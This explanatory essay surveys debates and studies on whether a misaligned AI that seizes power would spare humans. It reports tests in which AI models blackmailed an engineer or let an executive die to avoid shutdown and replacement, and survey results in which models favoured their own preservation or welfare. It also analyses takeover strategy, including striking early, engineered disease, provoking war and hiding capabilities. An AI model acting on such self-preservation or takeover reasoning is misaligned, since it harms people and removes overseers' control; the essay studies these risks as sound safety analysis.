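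In Soares's paraphrase of this argument, this kind of caring might have a 50 percent chance of arising again, since it arose in the only case seen so far. Facts about how humans in particular developed could lower that to 10 percent, but hardly to 0.1 percent, especially for such a slight preference. One case is weak evidence for any of these numbers, but it still makes it hard to justify near-certainty that an AI wouldn't care, unless there is a separate reason to think that humans are unusual.

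Christiano also argued that an AI with a messy set of preferences has many chances to end up caring slightly about humans. Suppose training gives an AI 1,000 separate preferences, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a wish to respect weaker creatures. The chance of at least one such wish is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. If the chance for each preference is only one in 100,000, the overall chance falls to about 1 percent. The argument therefore depends heavily on the chance for each preference, which nobody knows. It also works best if the preferences are independent, because an AI whose preferences all grew from one source would in effect get a single chance.

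He also argued that there would be almost no selection pressure against such a small preference. If one AI spends a millionth of its resources on people in every generation of its growth, and an equal rival spends nothing, the first AI takes about 690,000 generations to fall to half the rival's size. This calculation doesn't hold at the very beginning, when looking after eight billion people could take a large part of an AI's power.

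One commenter expected competition to wear down small preferences over many generations of AIs building other AIs. Another replied that an AI that wanted long-run power could do whatever it needed to compete and still keep a little concern for people. Such an AI might postpone acting on that concern until its position was secure, and people might not survive until then.

### Whether human kindness is an accident

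Yudkowsky has a separate reason for thinking humans are unusual. As Christiano summarized his view, human kindness depends on many accidents of history. Human ancestors had to trade favors but weren't clever enough to track favors or kinship exactly. They lived mostly among allies, and they understood other people through empathy. Later, people developed religion and a belief in objective morality. Evolution also had little time to change people once they were smart enough to work out when kindness didn't benefit them. Other species might have developed differently, so on this view perhaps 5 percent of aliens would be kind, and AIs trained with machine learning almost never would be.

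Christiano thought that such a long list supported his side. Nobody has shown that any item on it is unusually good at producing kindness, and other minds would have lists of their own. If kindness depended on a single accident, humans could easily be an extreme case. If it is the sum of ten small influences, their effects are more likely to average out, and a typical mind is more likely to resemble the human one. He added that AIs have plenty of influences that could make them kind. They learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and they are trained in a setting where kindness to humans is rewarded and everyone expects them to seem kind.

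Yudkowsky's standard reply is that training for a trait often produces something else. Evolution favored people who sought calories and had children, and their descendants eat ice cream and use condoms. An AI rewarded for kindness might likewise end up wanting something that only looked like kindness during training. Christiano found it odd to apply this argument to AIs but not to humans, whose kindness came from weaker pressures and still extends to creatures that can do nothing for them. He accepted that such arguments could lower the chance that an AI would care slightly about humans to 50 percent or somewhat less, but he called a figure near zero "a joke".

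Christiano also considered the objection that any species might pick out its own quirks after the fact and assume that other minds share them. The objection would apply if people had predicted that AIs would like art because humans do. But any civilization that builds a powerful AI has a reason to ask whether the AI will kill it, so he thought that kind species were no more likely than others to ask the question. This isn't quite right, because a species has to cooperate well to build an AI at all, and cooperative species may be kinder than minds in general. An AI trained by a company hasn't been selected for cooperation in this way.

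Christiano was impressed by one argument for expecting less kindness from AIs. Evolution shaped people while they were not very bright, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness often gets in the way during training, an intelligent system will eventually lose it. Christiano thought this would matter only if kindness were actually a handicap in training. It might well be, since companies increasingly train AIs on long tasks with measurable results, where protecting someone's interests can lower the score. But most such tasks don't involve sacrificing anyone, and training puts little pressure on a preference that almost never affects the score.

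Soares doubted that even humans would simply give weaker beings what they want. He said he might spend $5 to give every fish what it wants, but not if the money could instead help the fish in a way that eventually led them to "ascend" and learn the meaning of friendship. He guessed that humans who met a young alien civilization would teach it about friendship instead of just granting its wishes. He concluded that an AI might spend even a tiny budget for people on a nearby alternative it liked better.

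Christiano thought most people would handle the fish differently. If the fish could say that they hated the proposed help, he thought an ordinary person would try another kind. Some utilitarians might press on regardless, but he considered them exceptions. Both men were guessing about what humans would do with powers they have never had, so the one observed case is less clear than Christiano's first argument suggests. People have shown that they will spend money on weaker creatures, but not that they would respect those creatures' wishes if they could redesign them.

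### Whether caring survives reflection

Habryka accepted that an AI at roughly human level might care about people in something like the way people care about each other. He expected that concern to change beyond recognition as the AI became far more intelligent and worked out what its own values implied. He thought each word in "respecting the preferences of existing weak agents" contained hidden assumptions, and that a better understanding of the world might show "agent" or "preference" to be a confused idea.

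Habryka compared this to religion. Someone from a premodern society might be shocked that future people would do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. But people stopped making offerings because they no longer thought "gods" described anything real, not because they had become heartless. Habryka said he might conclude, after enough thought, that beings who happened to be alive in 2022 deserved no more consideration than all the beings who could exist instead. If an AI did keep some concern for humanlike minds, he expected it to care about an idealized version of them. For example, he speculated that a language model's ideal might be a mind much better than any person at producing internet text.

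Christiano replied that this amounted to a claim about human nature, that people who thought for long enough would be willing to destroy existing creatures to make room for better ones. He doubted that humans would lose 99 percent of their kindness in this way, and he thought most people would find the idea hard to believe. Even a 99 percent loss might leave enough kindness to spare a species like ours. If humans now give a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures, they would still give a hundred-millionth, ten times the billionth that sparing us might take. For Habryka's argument to succeed, long reflection would have to remove nearly all of this concern or redirect it entirely.

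Ryan Greenblatt thought Habryka's position implied that humans, on reflection, would choose their own extinction, which he found implausible. He could imagine wanting to end existing copies of himself to free up resources for something better, but only because he would accept that decision in advance. He expected to keep alive anyone who wanted to go on living. He also thought many humans or aliens would make trades or binding promises before they had reflected, so preferences that wouldn't survive reflection could still shape the future.

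A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* described a motive that might hold up better. An AI that learned from human culture could come to respect the boundaries of any being whose interests count, much as people think it wrong to barge into a stranger's home. Such an AI would have no wish to create humans if none existed, but it would leave existing humans alone, as it would a species of intelligent octopuses. The commenter thought that AIs with such norms would also build successors that respected them, even if the successors could achieve more by ignoring them.

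This motive avoids Habryka's difficulty about idealized humans, because it doesn't involve wanting any particular kind of human. An AI could still lose the motive if it decided that the boundary between one being and another is a confused idea. Neither side can test what reflection does to values. Habryka expected different people to reach very different conclusions after long reflection, and he took his uncertainty about his own conclusions as evidence that reflection is chaotic. If so, it is hard to be confident that reflection always ends without concern for living people.

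### What slight caring would buy

Soares wrote in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care a tiny bit about people, in a way that lasts once it is highly capable and has reflected, is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem. In his replies to Christiano, he called concern for something roughly humanlike "moderately likely", but he expects most versions of it to go badly for actual people. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares give examples of how this could happen, which they don't intend as predictions.

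| What the AI slightly wants | What people might get | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| To leave existing people alone | A free life on Earth or in a large habitat | Nobody outside steps in if one group enslaves the rest |
| To have some humans around | A reserve | A few thousand people satisfy the wish as well as billions |
| To grant people's wishes | Great power within a fixed budget | Somebody wishes for the end of humanity |
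| To have humans who suit its other tastes | Altered bodies and minds | The people who result may have little in common with those alive now |
| To have something humanlike | Nothing, because a replacement takes their place | Everyone alive dies |
| To satisfy every human desire | A world that also serves spite and revenge | Some lives are worse than death |

Granting people's wishes could go badly even if nobody wants to harm others. Soares pointed out that many teenagers hold foolish philosophies and might commit to them permanently if they had the power. An AI could separate people so that they couldn't kill each other, but all except the most careful might still ruin their own minds. It would also have to decide what it means to satisfy a baby's preferences, and whether the baby should grow up. Another AI might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s, when its training began,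 no matter how restrictive people came to find them.

Several of these outcomes come from one preference interfering with another. People who want to conserve nature might remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they could, or at least give the animals an anesthetic. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to make some changes too. This weakens the calculation with 1,000 preferences, which assumes the AI would act on each one separately. If only one in twenty kinds of caring left people reasonably well off, the chance of the AI having one of those kinds would be 5 percent, compared with a 63 percent chance of it caring in some way.

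Christiano rejected the idea that the right kind of caring is so narrow. He imagined a weaker species, able to talk and about as coherent in its wishes as humans are, arguing about whether the approaching humans would kill everyone. One member hopes that the humans will care a little and leave them a trillionth of the universe. Another insists that the humans will have strong opinions about how the species should live and will change it in ways as bad as murder. Christiano thought the second misunderstood how values work. People who try to respect others' wishes usually think about autonomy and self-determination, and they can avoid killing anyone without first working out what the others would want if they were perfectly wise.

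Vladimir Nesov suggested a simpler version. As a first approximation, an AI could treat people and their surroundings as a closed system, give it some computing power and never interfere. Yudkowsky and Soares consider nearly the same arrangement in their supplement, with digitized brains left to themselves in a simulation. In their scenario, the first people to master the simulated world become its permanent dictators. But free people on Earth could also end up under permanent dictators, and few would call that a reason to prefer extinction.

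How well people fare also depends on how much the AI cares about them. Christiano thought the possibility that it would store people's brains mattered if it gave them a trillionth of its concern, but that with a billionth they might not have to die. Soares thinks most people would call it death if industry destroyed their bodies and something later ran a copy of their brain, perhaps after changing it beyond recognition. He also counts replacing humanity with an improved imitation as killing everyone.

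Soares said the exchange was shifting him "somewhat" toward the view that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them in some direction it preferred. He thought the idea that random drives commonly produce preferences about existing creatures supported at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of this. He wasn't sure where he would end up, or whether he would put his confidence in everyone's death above 90 percent. The concession was limited, because he still didn't expect the people such an AI kept to fare well. Two years later, he and Yudkowsky still wrote that their best guess was that the hope of a small but pleasant future was an illusion.

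An AI that cares slightly about people could also keep them alive in misery for a very long time, if it wants them to exist but is wrong about what is good for them. An indifferent AI would have no reason to do this. A small preference against people could also decide their fate. Nobody in the exchange estimated how likely the worst cases are. The worst cases would need an AI that takes an interest in people but ignores their objections, which makes them less likely if Christiano is right about how caring usually works.

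### How people treat weaker animals

Much of the exchange relies on comparisons with how people treat animals. People keep nature reserves and pass laws against cruelty, but they also kill tens of billions of chickens a year. A commenter on LessWrong argued that this weakens the hope that a little kindness in an AI would be enough to save humans. People may give more than a millionth of their resources to animal welfare, but they give far more to things that hurt animals, such as producing meat, cheese and eggs.

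The comparison with farm animals is misleading in one respect. Farm animals suffer because people would have to give up a lot to spare them. Meat and dairy are a noticeable part of what most households buy and enjoy, so people willing to give up only a millionth of their resources for chickens would give up far too little to protect them. An AI that had no use for people would lose only about a billionth of its resources by sparing them. A fairer test is how humans treat animals that they could protect for a similarly small share of what they have.

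Humanity produces about $100 trillion a year, so a millionth of that is about $100 million and a billionth is about $100,000. Humanity clearly spends more than $100 million a year on wild animals. Yet many obscure snails and insects have died out when $100,000 a year might have saved them. Often nobody knew they were there, or people with no reason to care cleared the land and those who did care had no say in it. A civilization can have enough kindness overall without extending it to every creature.

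Humans would have some advantages over the snails. An AI would know that people existed and what they wanted, and people would have built it. Christiano thought there were many plausible ways for an AI to care a little about such a civilization. The AI would also have few other such species to consider, at least until it met aliens, while humans share the planet with millions of species. But if the AI gave every animal about the same weight as a person, it might spend the budget on nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth.

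Stronger groups of people have sometimes harmed weaker ones even when the two could talk and wanted similar things. Another commenter thought that Christiano overestimated human kindness, because people have often shown none to those outside their own group. Human culture produced both St. Francis, who preached to animals, and Spinoza, who in the commenter's account denied that animal suffering could matter. An AI that inherited "some human kindness" could fall anywhere in that range. A third commenter countered that rich people care more about nature reserves than struggling farmers do, because the rich already have enough food. An AI that controlled a solar system would be richer than any of them, but its wealth would help humans only if it already cared about them.

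People have seldom left even the animals they love unchanged. Dogs are safer and better fed than wolves, but people have bred them to be obedient and appealing, which fits Soares's point about editing better than Christiano's point about autonomy. Wildlife reserves fit Christiano's point better, since they show that people sometimes value leaving creatures alone. But biologists still know little about how to redesign a wild species, so it is unclear how much of this restraint comes from respect rather than lack of skill.

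### What today's models do

The choices current AI systems make are another source of evidence. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a score to each outcome so that the models usually chose the higher-scoring one. The larger models were surprisingly consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a loop in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

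Mazeika and colleagues used these scores to calculate how many units of one thing a model would trade for another. OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. If asked directly, the same model might deny preferring one nationality to another. An AI that acted on such values after a takeover might save some people before others, but it would care at least somewhat about all of them.

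The researchers also fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the scores for different quantities N of a good, and it often matched the choices very well. On this curve, each tenfold increase in the number of people saved adds the same value, so going from one survivor to 5,000 would provide 37 percent of the value of going from one survivor to eight billion. An AI with values like these might be fairly satisfied with a reserve of 5,000 people.

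The same curve helps answer the objection that an AI that cares slightly about people might still use all its resources for things it likes more. If the value of every good grows with its logarithm, an agent does best by dividing its resources in proportion to the weights, a. A goal with a billionth of the total weight gets a billionth of the resources, however much the agent has. Christiano described slight caring in this way, as a share of an agent's resources. But the curves describe answers about modest quantities, and a model might not follow them when dividing up galaxies.

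In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such values hold when the setting changes. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose among 50 outcomes with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of outcomes barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. The ranking within categories was much less stable, especially for animals, human lives and the model's own preservation. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. If GPT-4o's rates varied as much, the ten American lives might become four in another setting.

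A factor of two or three makes little difference to whether an AI would spare humans, because the amounts in dispute range from a millionth to a trillionth. Changes in which outcome a model ranks first are more worrying. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one person's death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing the video script, and in none in the other three settings. A model whose priorities change with the setting has no single set of values that anyone could use to predict what it would do with the world.

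In one of Anthropic's 2025 "agentic misalignment" tests, a model could avoid being shut down and replaced by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 percent. In a more extreme scenario, an executive was in a server room during a life-threatening emergency, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. VentureBeat reported that most of the models canceled it and let the executive die, which also prevented their replacement. VentureBeat described this setup as highly contrived.

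These results are alarming as evidence about takeovers, but they are less informative about what would happen afterwards. In the tests, a model that spared the person lost everything it had at stake. After a successful takeover, the AI would lose almost nothing by sparing people. Someone who would let a stranger drown to save their own life might still throw the stranger a rope if it took no effort. The tests show that a strong competing motive can override the models' concern for people, but not that the models have no concern at all.

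*Survive at All Costs* (2026) offers evidence on how far to trust a model's visible choices. In one experiment, models chose between following ethics and the law and putting their own preservation first, and the experiment distinguished a "superficial" choice from an "inner" one. DeepSeek-V3.1 took the risky option in about 10 percent of its superficial choices and about 86 percent of its inner ones, and the two agreed in only 17 percent of cases. The inner choice may not be the real one, since a model told to reveal hidden thoughts may produce what it has read in stories about AIs with hidden thoughts. But the gap shows that the answer depends strongly on how researchers ask.

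Developers now publish some of this evidence themselves. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview assesses the model's alignment and welfare. *Task Preferences*, a summary of the card, reports that the model chose improving its own welfare over being helpful in some minor way 83 percent of the time, more often than any other model Anthropic compared. Its least favorite tasks included harassment, sabotage and hacking. Trhlik and colleagues note that the card's results also shift substantially with who asks and how. Putting its welfare above minor favors doesn't make a model hostile to people, and its dislike of harmful tasks is mildly encouraging, but neither result is much evidence of how a model would act if it could have everything it wanted.

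### Why present behavior may not last

In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against treating alignment as a single scale. A model that behaves kindly 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily 95 percent kind, and it wouldn't necessarily leave people a fair share of the universe. It might behave kindly because that gets the best results in the situations it meets now, and the same preferences could make it act differently if it had far more options. They describe an AI with something like curiosity and something like a wish to conserve nature. Observers might call it humane, but once it was powerful enough, it might pursue its strange curiosity in ways that involve no consciousness and keep a version of humanity that it had altered to suit its preferences.

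Soares's point that people may seem unambitious only because nobody has offered them much power also applies to AI models. No model has had the option of remaking the world, so its choices among pet parrots and hypothetical lives are weak evidence of what it would prefer if it could have anything. This limits the alarming evidence as much as the encouraging evidence, since a model that cancels an emergency alert in a story hasn't shown what it would do if it securely controlled the solar system.

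Today's models rarely get the chance to examine and revise their own values over a long period, but a superintelligence could. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect a stray preference for "free people getting what they want" to disappear after such reflection. They also doubt that AIs would acquire this preference merely by reading about it, because they suspect that people pick up values from their surroundings due to peer pressure and a tribal past, which AIs don't share. Current models do reproduce human values when asked, and models from different companies rank saving lives above money. But a model could do this because it has learned to predict what people say, without having those values as goals of its own.

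Several commenters on LessWrong thought the debate had paid too little attention to the kind of AI that companies are building. Christiano and Soares mostly discussed minds in general, while today's systems first learn from an enormous amount of human writing and then go through training that rewards helpfulness and harmlessness. One commenter expected an AI built this way to begin with roughly as much kindness as people have, which later training could increase or reduce. Another also expected the first such AIs to be fairly nice, but thought nobody knew where a mind with many goals would settle after it began to revise them.

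A takeover would also be evidence that something had gone wrong with the AI's concern for people, since a system that cared about them as much as today's chatbots seem to would be unlikely to seize the world against their wishes. How much concern remained would depend on what went wrong. If training gave the AI a distorted version of what its developers wanted, some concern for people could easily survive, though perhaps in a form that leaves them altered or confined. If training gave it an unrelated goal, and it behaved kindly only to avoid being retrained, it would have no reason to stay kind after it won.

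## Deaths in the takeover itself and in races between AIs

Even an AI that still cared about people after training might kill many of them while taking power. Suppose it would give up a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive. Once secure, it would readily accept a month's delay for their sake. During the struggle, though, a gentler plan might lower its chance of winning from 90 percent to 89 percent, an expected loss of a hundredth of everything at stake. That is ten million times what it was willing to give up. In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt therefore doubts that an AI's caring slightly about humans would prevent many of the deaths in a takeover. An AI that ranked human survival among its main aims might avoid most of them.

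Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. His other main reasons are that weaker AIs may kill people while seizing power, and that AIs may have preferences that conflict with human survival. He considers each of these more likely than Soares's scenario, in which an indifferent AI kills people incidentally for their resources.

### What a few days are worth to a competitor

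An AI in full control would lose only about a trillionth of the reachable galaxies by delaying two days, but the same delay matters a great deal to an AI that is fighting an equally powerful opponent.

Suppose two AIs have the same amount of industry, and each doubles its industry every month. A two-day lead gives one of them about 5 percent more machines. If this raises its chance of defeating the other from 50 to 51 percent, the lead is worth 1 percent of everything, or ten billion times what the AIs as a group would lose from a two-day delay. The rival loses what the leader gains, so the AIs collectively gain almost nothing from hurrying. But neither can risk stopping to build shelters, or leaving farmland and power stations to people when the other side might seize them.

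People could also die in a purely industrial race. In the earlier example, an AI with 20 terawatts used 40 percent of its power to look after eight billion people. A rival with the same total power that used none of it on people would have 1.67 times as much left for growth. This disadvantage would shrink quickly. Once the AI's power had doubled five times, the same care would take only 1.25 percent of it. The temptation to abandon people would therefore be strongest in the first few years.

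Restraint by one AI might not save anyone. Suppose two equal AIs double their energy use on Earth every year, and one stops growing to keep the planet cool. Heat would still reach the same dangerous level less than a year later than if both had kept growing. The AI that stopped would fall behind, and people would still overheat unless it had built them shelters. Greenblatt similarly argues that AIs that dislike rapid growth would have to reach an agreement with the AIs that want it, or fight them.

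An agreement between the two AIs to share the work of protecting people equally would remove most of the pressure. Neither would fall behind, and their joint loss would again be a tiny share of what they could eventually reach. But each would need a way to check that the other was keeping its promise, at a time when cheating for a few days could decide who won. The American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* avoid this problem by handing over to Consensus-1.

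Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, races between AIs would kill few people, and human survival would depend on the winner's goals. Christiano's ranking fits a slower transition in which several AIs remain roughly equal for some time.

### War with humans

AIs and humans would also have reasons to avoid a war. Political scientists use the bargaining model of war to explain why most conflicts end in a deal. In the model, two sides are dividing a pot of resources, and fighting would destroy part of it, so some division is always better for both than war. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies this model to AIs with roughly human-level power. If each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and war destroys 20 percent of the pot, each can expect 40 percent of the pot from fighting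 (0.5 × 0.8), so both would prefer any division that gives each more than that.

The deal can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from war, and no division can give both sides that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought a war like this before. Many people may also refuse to believe that an AI could beat them.

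Another difficulty is that AIs keep getting stronger. Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of winning this year and will have a 90 percent chance next year. Humans can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the pot if they fight now. Next year the AI could expect 0.72 from a war, so it would have no reason to leave humans more than 0.28. Unless the AI could commit to keeping an earlier promise, humans would do better to attack now, and an AI that foresaw this might strike first. Goldstein compares this to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from becoming more powerful.

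Once a war began, it might be hard to limit. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies limit wars by recognizing the same conspicuous boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between ordinary and nuclear weapons. Countries can agree to spare each other's civilians because both have civilians. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory, and biological weapons may not harm them. Even if both sides wanted a limited war, they might find no shared rule that protected people. Goldstein suggests giving AIs some territory, partly to make such a rule possible.

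An AI might instead try to frighten people into giving up. Christiano thinks weaker AIs might make threats and carry some of them out. A threat can work without killing anyone if people believe it. But people would have little reason to believe threats from an AI that had hidden its abilities to avoid being shut down, so it might have to kill some people to prove what it can do.

### Attempts that fail

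An AI could kill many people even if its takeover attempt failed. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. These abilities may not arrive together, so an AI might be able to start a war or spread a disease well before it could survive the human response.

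The more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one will see an advantage in mass death. If there were 20, and each independently had a 5 percent chance of seeing such an advantage, the chance that at least one would see it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Greenblatt uses the same reasoning, without these numbers, to argue that precautions could save many lives even if they didn't stop a later takeover. For example, better defenses against disease would help against an AI that had no real chance of taking over.

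### How strength changes the toll

The bargaining model stops applying when one side is far stronger. Goldstein compares this case to people stepping on anthills, since the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. An AI that much stronger than humans wouldn't need to make a deal with them, but it would also gain little by killing them, because it could contain them with a tiny share of its resources.

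An AI only slightly ahead of humanity would face more threats from people. A commenter under the Redwood Research notes noted that people might launch missiles at it, sabotage its machines or build a competing AI. An engineered disease could remove most of these threats at once and make the rest of the AI's plan easier to predict. The commenter thought this was by far the most plausible route to total or near-total extinction. If so, a slow transition with no dominant AI, which Greenblatt considers likely, would be more dangerous in this respect than a sudden leap by one AI.

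Greenblatt replied that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that avoiding bloodshed is often the best strategy for coup leaders. Other commenters objected that coup leaders want people to rule, and that mass murder can bring sanctions that stop them from exporting their country's goods. An AI might not want people to rule or to trade with. Greenblatt accepted that mass killing might help an AI more than it helps a coup leader, so the comparison with coups is only somewhat reassuring.

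He had a better argument about timing. In *AI 2027*, killing people at the end adds almost nothing to the AIs' chances of success, and killing them earlier would have risked a strong response while the AIs were steadily gaining power anyway. An AI that people trust can often do better by waiting. He also questioned how much an AI would gain by killing 90 percent of people instead of 30 percent, since further deaths might not make its victory much more certain once governments and armies had stopped working.

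Rivals make waiting riskier for an AI planning a takeover. Suppose it would have a 60 percent chance of success if it struck now and a 90 percent chance if it waited a year. Striking now gives it better odds if there is more than a one-in-three chance that another AI will win in the meantime, since 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. Another commenter worried that this could lead an AI to provoke a nuclear war as the fastest way to win. AIs that faithfully served rival governments would face the same pressure, so solving alignment wouldn't remove it.

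The AIs with the most to gain from mass death may also be the least able to survive it. A weak AI has a strong reason to keep people alive if, like Sable, it still needs them to run power stations and factories. Greenblatt adds that it might want human allies during the transition, and mass killing would make them harder to keep.

The most dangerous period would begin when robots could keep the AI's machines running and end when the AI became strong enough to ignore human resistance. If it became that strong while it still needed human workers, there would be no such period. But the commenter who worried about nuclear war thought clumsy robots might be enough if they could build better ones, though he was unsure how they would fare after such a war.

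### Killing most people and killing everyone

An AI could win a war without killing everyone, and killing everyone would be much harder. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually all humans in every environment where they live and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The table shows how many people would remain if different shares of a population of eight billion died.

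| Share killed | Survivors | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 7.8 billion | Roughly the share that the Second World War killed |
| 90 percent | 800 million | About the world's population in 1750 |
| 99.99 percent | 800,000 | One large city |
| 99.9999 percent | 8,000 | Possibly still enough people to rebuild the species |

RAND studied this gap in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear war, disease or climate change, and left aside whether it would try.

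The team concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. It couldn't rule out extinction through disease or deliberate changes to the climate, but thought either would be immensely difficult, partly because some communities would isolate themselves. The AI would need to aim for extinction, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing. It would also have to operate without people, because causing extinction would take further action after society collapsed.

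Vermeer wrote that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. This doesn't rule out extinction through the waste heat of an AI economy far larger than any industry today.

The Existential Risk Observatory objected in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, that a superintelligence wouldn't have to limit itself to three methods, and that an AI would more likely take control first. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of its population. The same share of today's world population would be about a million people. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the Dutch soldiers who had already died in the fighting, and because humanity has no single government that could surrender for everyone.

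A commenter complained that the reply never described a method that would work, and that RAND had deliberately studied only the means of causing extinction. A defender of the reply answered that an AI in control could order some people to kill others, and would have billions of years to carry out any plan. The Nazi occupation of the Netherlands shows how control can make killing easier. Over five years, the occupiers and their collaborators deported about 107,000 Jews, and only about 5,000 survived.

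The obstacles RAND describes are a good reason to expect survivors even from a very violent takeover, but they would protect those survivors much less once an AI controlled the planet and people could no longer resist or hide.

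## Whether aliens or simulators could pay an AI to spare humans

An AI that had taken over and cared nothing about the surviving humans might still keep them alive if someone else paid it to. The payment could come from aliens it meets as it spreads through space, or from the makers of a simulation, if the AI suspects that its world is one.

### Aliens as buyers

Aliens might want humans out of pity or curiosity, or for reasons no human would recognize. The AI wouldn't need to share their motive, only to expect to gain more by selling humans than it lost by keeping them. Yudkowsky and Soares, who otherwise expect everyone to die, accept that such a sale is possible.

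An AI would probably wait a long time to meet aliens who could pay it to spare humans. David Matolcsi (2024) estimates in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that the nearest expanding aliens are at least 100 million light years away, since they would otherwise have conquered Earth already. If they and the AI both expanded at nearly the speed of light, they would meet after 50 million years or more.

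Storing brain scans for that long would be much easier than keeping people alive. Suppose a scan takes a petabyte (10^15 bytes) and the AI stores data as densely as DNA does, at about 2 × 10^17 bytes per gram. Scans of eight billion people would then weigh 40 tonnes. If each scan took a million times as much data, the archive would weigh 40 million tonnes, still only as much as a small mountain.

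By Greenblatt's figures, scanning human brains might delay the AI by about two days, a delay it would accept only for a very large payment. It could avoid most of the delay by scanning the dead while its factories kept growing, much as the robots do in *AI 2027*. The possibility of alien buyers is therefore a better reason to expect an archive of scans than to expect living people, and people disagree about whether an archive counts as survival.

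The buyers would also decide what happened to the people they bought. Soares's main guess for what follows a takeover is "oblivion", and his second guess is something weird. Kind aliens might give humans a home, but other bidders might want to reshape them. An AI could copy its scans of people and sell them to every bidder, so the same person might wake up in several places, some pleasant and some terrible.

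### From a threat to an offer

The idea of using simulations to protect people from AI goes back at least to 2007, when Rolf Nelson proposed it on a mailing list. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) quotes and explains his plan. Nelson promised that if humans ever built a friendly AI, he would have it recreate the rogue AIs that might have arisen instead. Each would run in a simulated world, and the friendly AI would turn off any that destroyed the simulated humanity. A real rogue AI couldn't be sure that it wasn't one of these copies, so it would have a reason to leave people alone.

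Nelson didn't expect too much from this. In *Things that could go wrong* (2007), he describes it as a possible "last line of defense", and the first problem he lists is that an AI might destroy the world before it considered whether it was in a simulation. Turchin adds that a rogue AI might doubt that Nelson would ever have access to a friendly one. Bostrom took up the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "anthropic capture". "Anthropic" refers to reasoning about which of many possible observers one is, and the AI is "captured" if this reasoning leads it to hold back because it is probably a simulated observer.

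Nelson's plan relies on a threat. Soares argues that a capable AI would ignore such threats, because an agent known to give in to them will receive more of them. Matolcsi also rejects threats, partly on moral grounds, and proposes a payment instead.

In his proposal, a human civilization that builds an aligned superintelligence and spreads through space runs many simulations of societies on the verge of building advanced AI. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators watch what it does. To pass their test, it must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also change its own code so that it will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes much more intelligent or starts testing whether its world is real.

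If the AI does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets, on condition that it doesn't torture anyone there. If it fails, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a server to run on. An AI in the real world wouldn't know whether it was in a simulation. It might make the change, expand through space, and only later conclude that nobody would simulate so large a universe, but by then it would have bound itself to protect Earth.

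### When sparing Earth pays

Let p be the probability that the AI assigns to being in one of these simulations. If it spares Earth, it gains ten planets with probability p and gives up one with probability 1 − p. Its expected gain is positive if 10p > 1 − p, which is true when p is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. The calculation assumes that the AI values every planet equally and trusts the simulators to hand over the ten planets. If it thought there was only a 50 percent chance that they would, p would have to exceed 1/6, or about 17 percent.

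The value of p depends on how often humans keep control. Suppose they do so in a fraction q of worlds like ours and run k simulations in each, while a misaligned AI takes over in the rest. Then p = qk/(qk + 1 − q). If humans keep control in 20 percent of worlds, one simulation in each makes p 20 percent, which is enough. If they keep control in only 1 percent, they need ten simulations in each and must set aside 100 planets, a trivial amount for a civilization with billions of galaxies.

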